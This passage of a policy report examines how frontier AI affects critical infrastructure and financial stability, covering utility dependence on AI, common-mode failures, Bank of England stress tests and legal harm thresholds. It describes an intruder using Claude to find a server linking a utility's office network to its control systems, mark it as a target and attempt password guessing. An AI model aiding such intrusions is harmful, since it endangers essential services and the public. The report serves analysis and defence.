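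Dragos found no sign that the intruder had set out to attack industrial equipment. While exploring the office network, Claude found a server linking the utility's offices to its operational technology, identified it as important and recommended it as a target. This took hours, considerably less time than an intruder working by hand would normally need. Claude then tried to log in with lists of likely passwords, but none worked, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

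In both the field case and the laboratory test, the models relied on known weaknesses and standard methods, and they reduced the time and expertise that the work required. Dragos also sells industrial security, but its conclusions do little to promote that business. It states that current models add no new industrial attack methods and that it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt plants autonomously.

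The failed login is not very reassuring. The attack took place in January 2026, before the release of any model that has completed AISI's ranges. A utility with a default password on the same server might have fared much worse.

None of this evidence can be used to estimate how often such attacks will happen, because that depends on whether someone wants to attack a plant, and a test assumes that someone does. Attackers have also caused damage in incidents that nobody has publicly attributed to AI. The same Help Net Security article reports that, over about six months, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. AI may have played an undetected part, since investigators learned of Claude's role in Monterrey only because they had the intruder's own files. But blaming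 models for every attack on a water utility would ignore the baseline of attacks that happen without AI.

There is just as little evidence on physical damage. A test in which a model moves a robotic arm under supervision shows that the model can cause a physical effect. But to cut off a town's water, an attacker would also have to defeat safety devices and backup pumps, and keep staff from taking manual control until the tanks were empty.

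### The same models in defence

Defenders can use the skills that these tests measure. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in their own research platform. Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* mentions a similar test of the company's own product under Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview.

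Finding a flaw helps a defender only if somebody fixes it. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to patch within hours instead of days. A plant that can install updates only during a planned shutdown will struggle to follow that advice, and an attacker doesn't have to wait for the shutdown. Faster discovery of flaws could therefore favour attackers in industrial systems even if it favours defenders in ordinary software. The NCSC's other recommendations, such as limiting which systems can be reached from the internet and rehearsing recovery, look more practical for a water utility.

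Models have done less well at noticing attacks. Simbian, a security company, gave 11 models the records of 105 attack procedures and asked them to find the attackers. Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that none passed. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* gives the best average as 46%, for Claude Opus 4.6, against a pass mark of 50%. Simbian concludes that defence is harder for models than attack. That may be true, but Opus 4.6 had not completed The Last Ones either, and the two tests are scored on different scales. Simbian's test, from April 2026, also included none of the models that have since beaten AISI's harder ranges.

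In separate tests, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (August 2026) compared 18 US and Chinese models as attackers. More encouragingly, countermeasures designed for AI attackers cut their success by more than 95%, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. Booz Allen sells AI-based security tools, including a new one, so operators should ask for an independent test before relying on that figure. Utilities and grid operators could also run their own tests with Stormbreaker, a US Department of Energy tool that can test a model as an attacker or a defender and makes the scenario harder until the model fails.

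## How is the dependence of essential services on AI assessed?

Even without an attack, an AI tool can disrupt an essential service by making a mistake, behaving differently after an update or going offline. If the tool has worked well for years, staff may have lost the skills to take over, so a good reliability record does not show that the service could cope with a failure.

There is little good data on how much operators already rely on AI. Mukkamala, in *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover*, puts the share of North American utilities using "AI-related technologies" at about 81%. A category that broad probably includes utilities that would only be inconvenienced by losing AI, such as one that summarises its meetings with a chatbot, as well as utilities whose pumps follow an AI schedule and whose storage tanks could empty without it.

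### The framework for UK infrastructure

The research institute RAND Europe is working with AISI on a way to monitor this dependence across UK infrastructure. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* divides the problem into three parts:

- The extent of AI exposure, which here means how much an operator uses AI and for what, not the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up.
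- The sources of fragility, such as reliance on a few vendors, loss of skills among staff, systems that nobody can see into, weak governance, and connections through which a failure can spread.
- The maturity of safeguards, meaning how well the operator has prepared to manage a failure and recover from it.

Ordinary performance figures may not show dependence on AI. A utility whose staff are losing their manual skills will probably look more efficient each year until its AI tool fails.

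The researchers are collecting detailed evidence on energy and water, and also analysing food and telecoms. They combine desk research with surveys and expert interviews, then check the framework in workshops with operators, regulators, policymakers and academics. They use scenario exercises to study risks that have not yet appeared. These methods suit a subject with few public records, but they depend on operators knowing where they use AI and being willing to discuss its weaknesses, possibly in front of a regulator. Some industrial equipment now comes with AI built in, so an operator could leave it out of a survey without realising it was there.

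The framework is still in development, and RAND Europe's description of it contains no indicators or findings for any of the four sectors. The industry body techUK also sees a gap in basic information, and in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* it asks the government to map where operators use AI and who is responsible for it.

### An illustration for a water company

The indicators and readings below are invented examples of what each part of the framework might measure at a water company, and do not come from RAND Europe.

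| Part of the framework | Possible indicator | Source of the figure | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of AI exposure | Share of water pumped on schedules that an AI tool sets without an operator's approval | Control-system logs | 70% |
| Sources of fragility | Share of operators who have run a pumping station by hand in the past year | Shift and training records | 25% |
| Maturity of safeguards | Time staff need to take over a station in an unannounced drill | Drill records | 2 hours |

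To learn whether customers would lose their water, an assessor needs to combine the drill result with facts about the plant:

safety margin = hours of water in the tank − hours to notice the failure − hours to take over

If the tank holds six hours of water, staff notice the failure after one hour, and they need two hours to take over, the margin is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 hours. If the experienced operators retire and taking over then needs six hours, the margin falls to −1 hour and the taps run dry for an hour, even though the AI tool is as reliable as before.

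Averaging the three readings into one score would hide that a company pumping 70% of its water on AI schedules with a three-hour margin is safer than one pumping 20% with no margin. The assessment also depends on how well people set the schedules before. If tanks often ran low then, the tool may be worth using even if staff occasionally have to take over manually.

### The case for acting early

*Load-Bearing*, a paper the Carnegie Endowment published in December 2026 after a year of research, looks at the same problem in the US. Pendleton and colleagues conclude that operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. They are also concerned that a handful of private companies supply the technology.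 In a 2024 paper, they warned about similar concentration in cloud computing, and several large outages have followed.

They recommend that governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies use established methods now to make technology resilient, before AI is so deeply built into infrastructure that changes become too difficult or expensive. They think the current wave of investment can bear the cost.

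The internet comparison supports this, since adding security to an old control system is much harder than designing it in from the start. But detailed rules written now might not suit the AI of 2030. For example, a rule about checking a chatbot's answers does little to control an agent that changes settings itself. This is a good reason to start with measures that work for any model, such as drills in manual operation and spare equipment.

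Competition is another reason operators and governments might delay safeguards. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that delaying them is a mistake even for a country that mainly wants to win the AI race. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex, tightly connected systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. If so, a country's net benefit from AI is its gains minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, and a country that recovers well can overtake one that developed AI sooner. Jackson's four scenarios show that the argument is coherent but not how large the losses will be.

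### Advice for operators

The most detailed public advice comes from nine government agencies in seven countries, in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). According to this guidance, predictive models, which learn patterns from sensor data, typically work close to a plant's equipment, where they spot faults or forecast maintenance needs. Large language models typically work in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

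An assessment of a frontier model reveals only a limited amount about a utility today, because much of a plant's dependence on AI may be on small predictive models that no frontier developer has tested. That could change as vendors put AI agents into control rooms, so an assessor should check which kind of AI a plant uses before attributing the risk to frontier models or to small predictive ones.

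The agencies also recommend finding out how many of a tool's alarms are false, compared with how often real faults occur. Rare faults make this comparison surprisingly bad. Suppose that a company monitors 200 pumps, and that on any day one pump in 1,000 is about to fail. A tool catches 90% of these failures and raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy pumps:

real warnings per day = 200 × 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.18

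false alarms per day = 200 × 0.999 × 0.02 ≈ 4

Staff would get about 22 false alarms for each real one. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns. Operators may also start to ignore the alarms, and a tool that detects 90% of failures would then prevent far fewer than 90% of them.

To limit dependence, the agencies advise operators to train staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. They also advise operators to test a tool away from the live plant first, and to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. A person should approve important actions, because a tool that controls equipment directly can make a problem worse before staff notice it.

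The guidance includes an invented business case for a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Success means 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better overall equipment effectiveness. The only operational risk the business case lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. It leaves out the risk that the tool misses a failure in a generator nobody has inspected because they were waiting for a warning. None of the success measures would show whether the maintenance team could still cope without the tool.

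Returning to manual control also works best when conditions are normal. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI designed for statistically predictable uncertainty struggles with crises and cascading failures that go beyond its training assumptions. A pump scheduler might therefore fail when a record heatwave coincides with a power cut and the staff who should take over are already busy. Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes of human oversight and match them to sectors by task complexity, risk level and severity of consequences. A utility could also run its takeover drill in a simulation of such a crisis.

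In a draft concept note from April, NIST (2026) sets out the related aim that AI systems in infrastructure should "degrade gracefully and transparently" and alert their human supervisors. The pump scheduler, for example, could report that the weather is outside the range of its training data and hand over to them while the tanks are still full.

### Common-mode failure

An operator can follow all this advice and still contribute to a wider failure. In a common-mode failure, many systems fail at once because they share a component or supplier. Suppose that ten utilities each use an AI tool that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly five utilities fail on the same day is

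252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.000000024

where 252 is the number of ways to choose five utilities out of ten. Adding the chances of six or more failures hardly changes the result, which is about 2 in 100 million. The utilities could expect such a day about once in 110,000 years.

If all ten utilities use the same supplier, and its outages cause all the failures, they fail together on 1% of days, or three to four times a year. The average number of failures is 0.1 a day in both cases, so a regulator that looked only at each utility's reliability would see no difference.

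The number of suppliers matters in a less obvious way:

| Arrangement | Average failures per day | Chance that five or more fail together | Chance that all ten fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent suppliers | 0.1 | 2 in 100 million | Practically zero |
| Five suppliers, two utilities each | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Two suppliers, five utilities each | 0.1 | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
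| One supplier | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Moving from one supplier to two doubles the chance of losing at least five utilities, because an outage at either supplier is now enough to cause this, but it makes losing all ten a hundred times less likely. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many failures the region can handle at once, for example with shared repair crews and water tankers.

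Even a rare shared fault can cause most of the failures that affect many tools at once. If each of ten tools fails independently on 0.9% of days, and a shared fault stops all ten on another 0.1%, five or more fail together on about 1 day in 1,000. That is roughly 40,000 times as often as if all failures were independent.

Shared dependencies can be hard to see, because ten vendors with different names may all have built their products on one developer's model or rent computers from one cloud provider. Mukkamala cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for about 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, the usual way to build a model into another product. The three largest cloud providers took about 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Mukkamala's company sells security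 services, and neither figure is specific to utilities, but both suggest that it would be unwise to assume vendors are independent of one another. Tools from unrelated suppliers can also fail together in a heatwave if they were all trained on data from the same mild summers.

Conventional technology already fails this way. The Hindustan Times opinion article *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages* describes a week in 2026 when Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, had a day-long outage. One day is less than 0.3% of a year, well below the 1% in the example, but customers of the same cloud service can all lose it at once, however reliable their own systems are. In the same week, the US aviation regulator stopped flights nationwide because of a single router. The article suggests that frontier models could search infrastructure for other single points of failure.

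Repairs can also go wrong without an attacker. In Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, a group of infrastructure companies acknowledges that a change meant to improve a system can interrupt a service. It recommends careful testing and staged rollouts, which also help with AI updates. If a supplier serves ten towns' utilities and updates one a week before the rest, a fault that appears within that week will affect one town instead of ten.

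A common-mode failure also slows recovery, because every site needs the same people at once. Suppose the water company from the illustration has four stations, each with six hours of stored water, and one crew that needs two hours to get a station running by hand. If one station fails and nobody notices for an hour, the crew has it running within three hours of the failure. If an AI outage stops all four, the crew finishes at hours three, five, seven and nine, and two of the tanks run dry. The company could pass a separate drill at every station and still fail in a real outage, so a useful drill would switch off the tool everywhere at once, at least in simulation.

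If enough services rely on the same AI suppliers, those suppliers start to resemble critical infrastructure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate them as critical infrastructure, based on four criteria from CISA, including whether a disruption would have debilitating effects. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises the group's argument that one attack on AI systems could have cascading effects across industries. This is plausible, but showing it would require figures on dependence that governments have only begun to collect.

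### The power that AI needs

AI itself depends on an essential service, electricity. The world's data centres used an estimated 485 TWh in 2025, an average of about 55 GW. The Atlantic Council's *The road to the AI Impact Summit* reports that global demand for data centres could triple by 2030 and is already putting pressure on electricity grids.

Sudden changes in demand can be as hard for a grid to handle as growth. When a fault briefly disturbs the voltage, large computing sites may switch to their own backup power to protect their equipment. The grid then loses their demand within moments and must cut generation to match. Nieboer's *Faults, Bottlenecks and an Energy Superpower* reports that a fault in the Virginia utility Dominion's area moved about 3,800 MW of demand onto backup power on 22 July 2026. It was the largest such transfer that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced.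 Nieboer also cites a count of 26 large losses of computing load during routine voltage disturbances from 2023 to 2025. Batteries placed between the grid and the computers can keep a site connected through many such disturbances.

Testing one model cannot show how AI affects the electricity grid, because the effects come from all the data centres the industry builds. A tester can measure the electricity a model uses per answer, but the strain on a grid depends on where companies put their data centres, how many they build and how the sites respond to a fault. If a developer withheld one model, it would probably use the same computers for another, so the effect of withholding it could be close to zero. Grid operators can assess the build-out better than model evaluators can, using requests for new connections and records of past faults.

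### What developers could supply, and what only operators know

A developer can provide evidence about its model that no water company could collect alone. The most useful evidence would be advance notice of updates, with a description of what changed and a period in which customers can keep using the old version. Notice should also cover loss of access. Mukkamala reports that one model provider sharply cut a coding start-up's direct access with less than five days' warning. A utility would need more time than that to test a replacement and retrain its staff.

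Reliability data should include the length of each outage as well as the average availability. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. This could mean about 525 one-minute outages or a single outage of nearly nine hours. A company with six hours of water in its tanks would hardly notice the short outages, but the long one would empty the tanks unless staff took over.

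The developer could also test fallbacks by cutting off a model's data feed and recording whether the model stops, warns the user or carries on with old readings. It could rerun a customer's typical tasks on the previous version, or on a smaller model that works offline, and report how much worse the results are. CISA and its partners tell operators to ask vendors whether products can run without constant access to the cloud, and to insist on being able to switch AI features off. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately.

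Only the operator knows what happens in the plant when the AI tool stops: how much water is in the tanks, who is on shift, whether the manual controls work, and when anyone last used them. The developer may not know that a water company uses its model. Most UK operators buy their AI instead of building it, according to techUK, so there is often a vendor between the operator and the developer. The purchase contract is therefore a good place to require update notices and outage records, as long as the vendor can get them from the developer.

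Someone also has to combine the operators' answers, because no single utility can see that nine others rely on the same model. The UK already has a regime for critical suppliers to the financial sector, and its government is considering wider reporting. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in October 2026 AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. Reports of near misses would be especially useful for studying dependence, because if an operator restarts a failed pump in time, the failure does not appear in the figures for interrupted supply.

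Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, warns in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the reporting duty is only under consideration and might apply to the operators of essential services but not to AI companies. A regulator might then learn, for example, that ten water companies had lost their pump schedules on the same afternoon, but would have to work out for itself that one developer had updated its model that morning.

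## How do central banks test the effects on banks and markets?

Banks share technology suppliers, as water companies do. They also lend to and trade with one another, so trouble at one bank can hurt others whose own systems are working. Central banks study this danger with stress tests, which assess whether institutions could withstand a severe but plausible scenario. The Bank of England plans to include frontier AI in one of its tests in 2027.

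### How a stress test works

The Bank of England's *Stress testing* gives the purpose as finding out whether firms are prepared for the worst. A typical test has four steps:

1. The central bank writes a scenario, such as a deep recession or the loss of a large cloud provider.
2. Each firm works out what the scenario would do to it.
3. The central bank compares the answers with a limit that it chose beforehand.
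4. Firms that breach the limit repair the weakness, for example by raising money or building a backup system.

The best-known tests are about capital, the bank's own money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. FF News' *Bank of England launches the 2025 Bank Capital Stress Test* describes a scenario for the seven largest UK lenders that combined deep recessions at home and abroad with falling asset prices and higher interest rates. In simplified form, the calculation is

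capital ratio after the stress = (capital − losses) ÷ risk-weighted assets

where riskier loans count for more in the assets. Take an invented bank with £15 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets. If the scenario costs it £8 billion, its ratio falls from 15% to 7%. With a limit of 8%, it would have to find another £1 billion.

A good result can lead a regulator to relax its rules. After the 2025 test, the Bank of England proposed lowering its benchmark for lenders' capital from 14% to 13%, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

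Capital does little to help a bank's customers get their wages if its computers are down and it can't send payments. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks to the whole financial system. *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world*, by FPC member Liz Oakes, explains that the committee first concentrated on capital after the global financial crisis and now focuses more on keeping "vital services" such as payments, lending and insurance running. The limit on disruption to these services is called an impact tolerance, which might be the number of hours that payments may stop.

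In a stress test, the central bank examines the institution, and the frontier model is only part of the scenario. The central bank can assume that an attacker has a capable model, so it needs neither access to one nor an estimate of how likely the attack is. The result also stays useful for longer than that of a model evaluation, because a bank that needs two days to restore its payments has a problem whichever model the attacker used.

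But a developer deciding whether to release a model would learn little from such a test. The central bank also needs evidence of what models can do, or its scenario may be too mild or unrealistic. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) uses AISI's cyber results for this purpose.

### Preparing for AI-assisted attacks

In April 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee published a letter from Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden disagreed and wrote that the Bank was already using scenario analysis and simulations, as CNA reported.

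Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview the week before. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said that the company might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". At the start of the month, the FPC had judged that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the system. Mythos Preview raised a different concern, because attackers can use it even against a bank that uses no AI.

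In May, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which brings together financial firms and authorities, discussed frontier models with the National Cyber Security Centre. The Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority also warned in a joint statement that current models' cyber skills already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at higher speed and lower cost. In July, the Bank launched a forum where large financial firms with access to frontier models share what they learn with the authorities.

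The Bank's July report set out three scenarios, which differ in how far models improve, how quickly attackers get them and how fast firms fix their software.

| Scenario | Known but unfixed flaws | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders stay ahead | Roughly stable | Constant patching, faulty updates and reliance on a few AI suppliers |
| Large firms adapt, but others lag | Less of a problem at large firms | An attack on a shared supplier, or on power or telecoms, disrupts several banks |
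| Attackers get ahead | Rising sharply | Attackers exploit similar flaws at many firms, disrupting payments and trading |

Even the first scenario is worse than the past, because people have to fix the flaws that AI finds. The Bank of England cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose May update covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, most of them found by frontier models. Its updates usually cover fewer than five. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

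Each fix can itself break something:

outages from patching = number of patches × chance that a patch causes an outage

If a bank installs 200 patches a month and one in 200 causes an outage, it has one outage a month. With 1,000 patches it has five. To get back to one, it would have to cut the failure rate to one in 1,000 while installing patches five times as fast. These invented figures illustrate how models could disrupt payments by increasing the number of patches, even if only defenders used them.

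The Bank describes its scenarios as indicative. They can help a bank decide what to prepare for, but not estimate how likely a system-wide failure is.

### The tests planned for 2027

Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report from October, describes the Bank's system-wide exploratory scenario, which follows a shock through banks, funds and investors as they react to one another, rather than examining firms one by one. One person familiar with the matter said turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the next scenario, but another said nobody had made a decision. The current exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in AI valuations and a setback to AI's development as part of a global recession.

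Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank confirmed in its November Financial Stability Report its plan to include frontier AI in the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST). The 2027 test will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, and how individual firms and the wider sector would respond and restore their services.

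The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* summarises what earlier rounds found. In 2022, firms worked out the effects of corrupted data in a retail payments system. One lesson was that they should plan to reduce the harm as well as find another way to make payments. For example, if someone's wages don't arrive, the bank can let them overdraw.

The 2024 test, on services that financial firms provide to one another, showed that firms need to decide carefully when to disconnect. A bank that suspects an intruder at a clearing house may cut its connection to protect itself. If every bank does the same, payments stop even though the clearing house still works. An attack at machine speed would leave less time to decide, so this decision seems especially useful to test in a scenario that includes AI.

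The 2026 test is about the loss of a cloud provider. The Bank launched it in April 2026 and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027. If the AI test takes as long, its findings will come out in 2028, when attackers will have considerably better models. Its assumptions about the speed of an attack may be out of date by then, though weaknesses in staffing or backups will probably still be relevant.

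CORST's fourth step is also weak. Participation is voluntary, the Bank invites the most important firms in rotation, and it publishes general themes. The firm with the worst backups could decline to take part, and a regulator would have to find out about them some other way.

CBEST is the Bank's framework for security tests that draw on intelligence about real attackers. Business Quarter reports that the Bank is updating it to reflect attackers' changing capabilities. Using a frontier model as the attacker in a CBEST test would show how a particular bank's defences perform, which a written scenario can't. The authorities also planned an exercise for December 2026 to practise coordinating their own response to several AI-related incidents at once.

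Firms expect the threat to grow. Business Quarter reports that in research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. The figure reflects the effects firms expect from models, including those used by attackers, rather than how much the firms use AI themselves.

The consultancy KPMG (2026) reports that more than nine in ten banking executives think their bank could withstand a large-scale AI disruption, but about half said they had tested for one only once, and more than a quarter had never done so. KPMG advises banks and so has an interest in more testing, but executives' confidence is poor evidence that their banks are prepared if they have hardly tested for a disruption.

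### Herding

The April letter also covered herding, a danger that can arise without an attacker, when many traders buy or sell the same thing at the same time. AI agents could cause herding if many funds use the same model, because the agents may all react to news in the same way.

Imagine that a chipmaker cuts its sales forecast. Ten funds each use an AI agent to decide whether to buy or sell £100 million of its shares, and every £100 million of net selling lowers the price by 1%:

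first fall = (funds selling − funds buying) × 1%

If the price drops by more than 5%, risk limits force all ten funds to sell another £50 million each. The extra £500 million of sales lowers the price by a further five percentage points.

| Funds selling | Funds buying | First fall | Forced selling adds | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2% | 0 | 2% |
| 7 | 3 | 4% | 0 | 4% |
| 8 | 2 | 6% | 5 points | 11% |
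| 10 | 0 | 10% | 5 points | 15% |

Ten agents built on the same model might all sell, whereas agents built on different models might split six to four between buying and selling and barely move prices. A single extra seller can also do disproportionate damage, since one fund switching from buying to selling can turn a 4% fall into an 11% one. An evaluator who tested the model on its own would miss both effects, because they would see only one reasonable sale of £100 million.

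Forced selling already happens without AI agents, so tests of the agents' effects should include it in their baseline. The Bank of England's November *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) describes a sharp fall in AI-related shares after the US midterm elections, which some hedge funds made worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. In South Korea, funds that borrow to magnify their gains and losses from market movements had to sell as prices fell, which can push prices down further.

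MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK's financial system* reports that the Bank is working with other central banks to study herding. One of its projects, Logos, is a collaboration with the London centre of the BIS Innovation Hub, part of an international institution owned by central banks. In Logos, agents that run on large language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and researchers watch how they behave. The Bank's July report explains the project's aim but gives no results, so Logos isn't yet evidence that such agents herd.

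A convincing experiment would run the same market with one model for all the agents, with a mixture of models, and with one model but different instructions for each agent. If different instructions alone stopped the agents from herding, regulators would have less reason to worry about funds sharing a model supplier. The result might still not apply to real markets, where pension funds or human traders may buy once a share looks cheap.

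The risk from autonomous trading is probably small for now. The Bank of England says trading firms use the more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding support and surveillance. The Bank thinks firms may rely on them more directly if they start to beat older trading models in tests. Competing funds could then adopt the same model on the same evidence.

### Suppliers that many banks share

The UK has a regime for critical third parties, which are companies whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The Treasury decides which companies to designate, and the financial regulators then oversee the services those companies provide to the sector.

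In April, the Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, said the powers were "sitting unused". Lucy Rigby, a Treasury minister, told the committee that the government expected to make its first decisions during the year, but she would not name the companies under consideration, according to CNA.

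The Treasury had therefore designated no AI or cloud company by April. In late November, after outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft, the FPC still stressed the importance of "continuing to operationalise" the regime. The committee's impatience seems justified, at least for cloud companies, since banks already depend on them and an outage could happen before the Treasury designates them.

The Bank of England acknowledges that designating suppliers under the regime would only partially address some of the risks from frontier AI. One likely reason is that the regime applies to suppliers, but an attacker can use a model that no British bank buys, including an open-weight one. Some shared suppliers may also be too small to qualify.

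From 18 March 2027, financial firms will have to report their important suppliers to the regulators in a common format. This should reveal when many banks rely on one company, but perhaps not when their vendors all use the same AI model.

Many of these suppliers serve banks worldwide, so other authorities face the same problem. The Bank's July report cites International Monetary Fund (IMF) work on how AI-assisted attacks could spread through shared technology. The IMF has also pointed out that AI systems give variable outputs, while payment systems need predictable ones. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, began consulting in June on sound practices for adopting AI.

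The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns of rising cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few suppliers. The US Treasury and the Bank of England jointly chair the G7's group on cyber risk in finance, although its recent roadmap is about quantum computing. All this guidance and analysis can help banks prepare, but it doesn't show whether a particular bank could restore its payments in time.

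### The debt behind AI

Companies' borrowing to build AI could also harm banks and markets. The Bank of England expects the five largest builders of data centres (Meta, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026. That is about 8% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the wider AI sector issued more debt than most governments, including Britain's, borrow in a year.

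Some of the funding is circular. A chipmaker invests in an AI company, which uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The sale is real, but it is weak evidence that anyone else wants the product. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

Lenders lose money if AI companies earn less than expected, which could happen because models disappoint, customers adopt them slowly or cheaper rivals take the business. No model evaluation measures this risk. A disappointing model would ease concerns about cyberattacks but alarm the developer's bondholders.

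For the July report, the Bank's staff examined a hypothetical collapse in AI valuations. In this scenario, US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points. UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Higher borrowing costs account for about 1.1 points of that fall, and lower share prices for about 0.8 points.

UK banks had already proved resilient in stress tests with harsher economic conditions, including the 2025 test. Those results are reassuring about the banks' capital, but the AI scenario assumes that the markets for British and US government debt keep working well. The Bank's staff acknowledge that the consequences could be more serious if those markets came under pressure. AI companies are also borrowing quickly, so lenders' exposure to them may grow between tests.

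The recent falls in share prices are only a mild test. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that major indices lost around 4–6% over three months, with limited effects on other markets. A 45% fall could force far more investors to sell, including those who have to sell government bonds to cover their losses on shares.

A cyberattack could also happen during such a fall. Attackers might disable a cloud provider that banks use, which would interrupt payments and perhaps lower the share prices of the companies that had borrowed to build data centres. Banks would then need both capital to cover their losses and working systems to process customers' payments. The Bank tests capital and operations separately, and a bank could pass both tests but still struggle if the losses and the outage came in the same week.

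## How large must a harm be to count, and how are losses estimated?

Rules for frontier models need a threshold for harm, since almost any product with millions of users will harm some of them. California and New York set theirs in deaths and dollars, while the EU describes the kinds of harm that matter but gives no figures. Gradual job losses don't count under the two state laws, and some very expensive blackouts wouldn't either.

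### The EU's definition

Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the value chain, from the developer to the firms that build on its model and their customers.

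The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns this into a procedure that developers can sign up to as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. A developer first lists the risks its model might pose, drawing on a long set of examples that includes major accidents, critical infrastructure and economic security. It then decides which of them are systemic. Four risks go on the list whatever the developer decides:

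- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The drafters chose these four partly in light of international approaches to AI risk, which recital 110 of the Act mentions. A developer therefore has to consider economic security, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk to it, which it can't do with cyberattacks.

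Gradual harm can count under the Code, which lists speed and irreversibility as features that contribute to a systemic risk but requires neither. Dependence on AI could also count, because the Code lists unreliable performance and a model's access to critical infrastructure as possible sources of risk.

The developer has to estimate the probability and severity of harm for every systemic risk it identifies. It can express these estimates as ranges in percentages and euros, or in words such as "unlikely" and "high". For the four mandatory risks, it has to set measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. That flexibility is sensible for employment, because no particular benchmark score marks the point where job losses begin.

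### The thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 is much more specific. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The model also has to do one of three things:

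- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). Because rival foundation models don't count as other sources, this works as a simple baseline of a world with no foundation models, rather than one without only the model being assessed.

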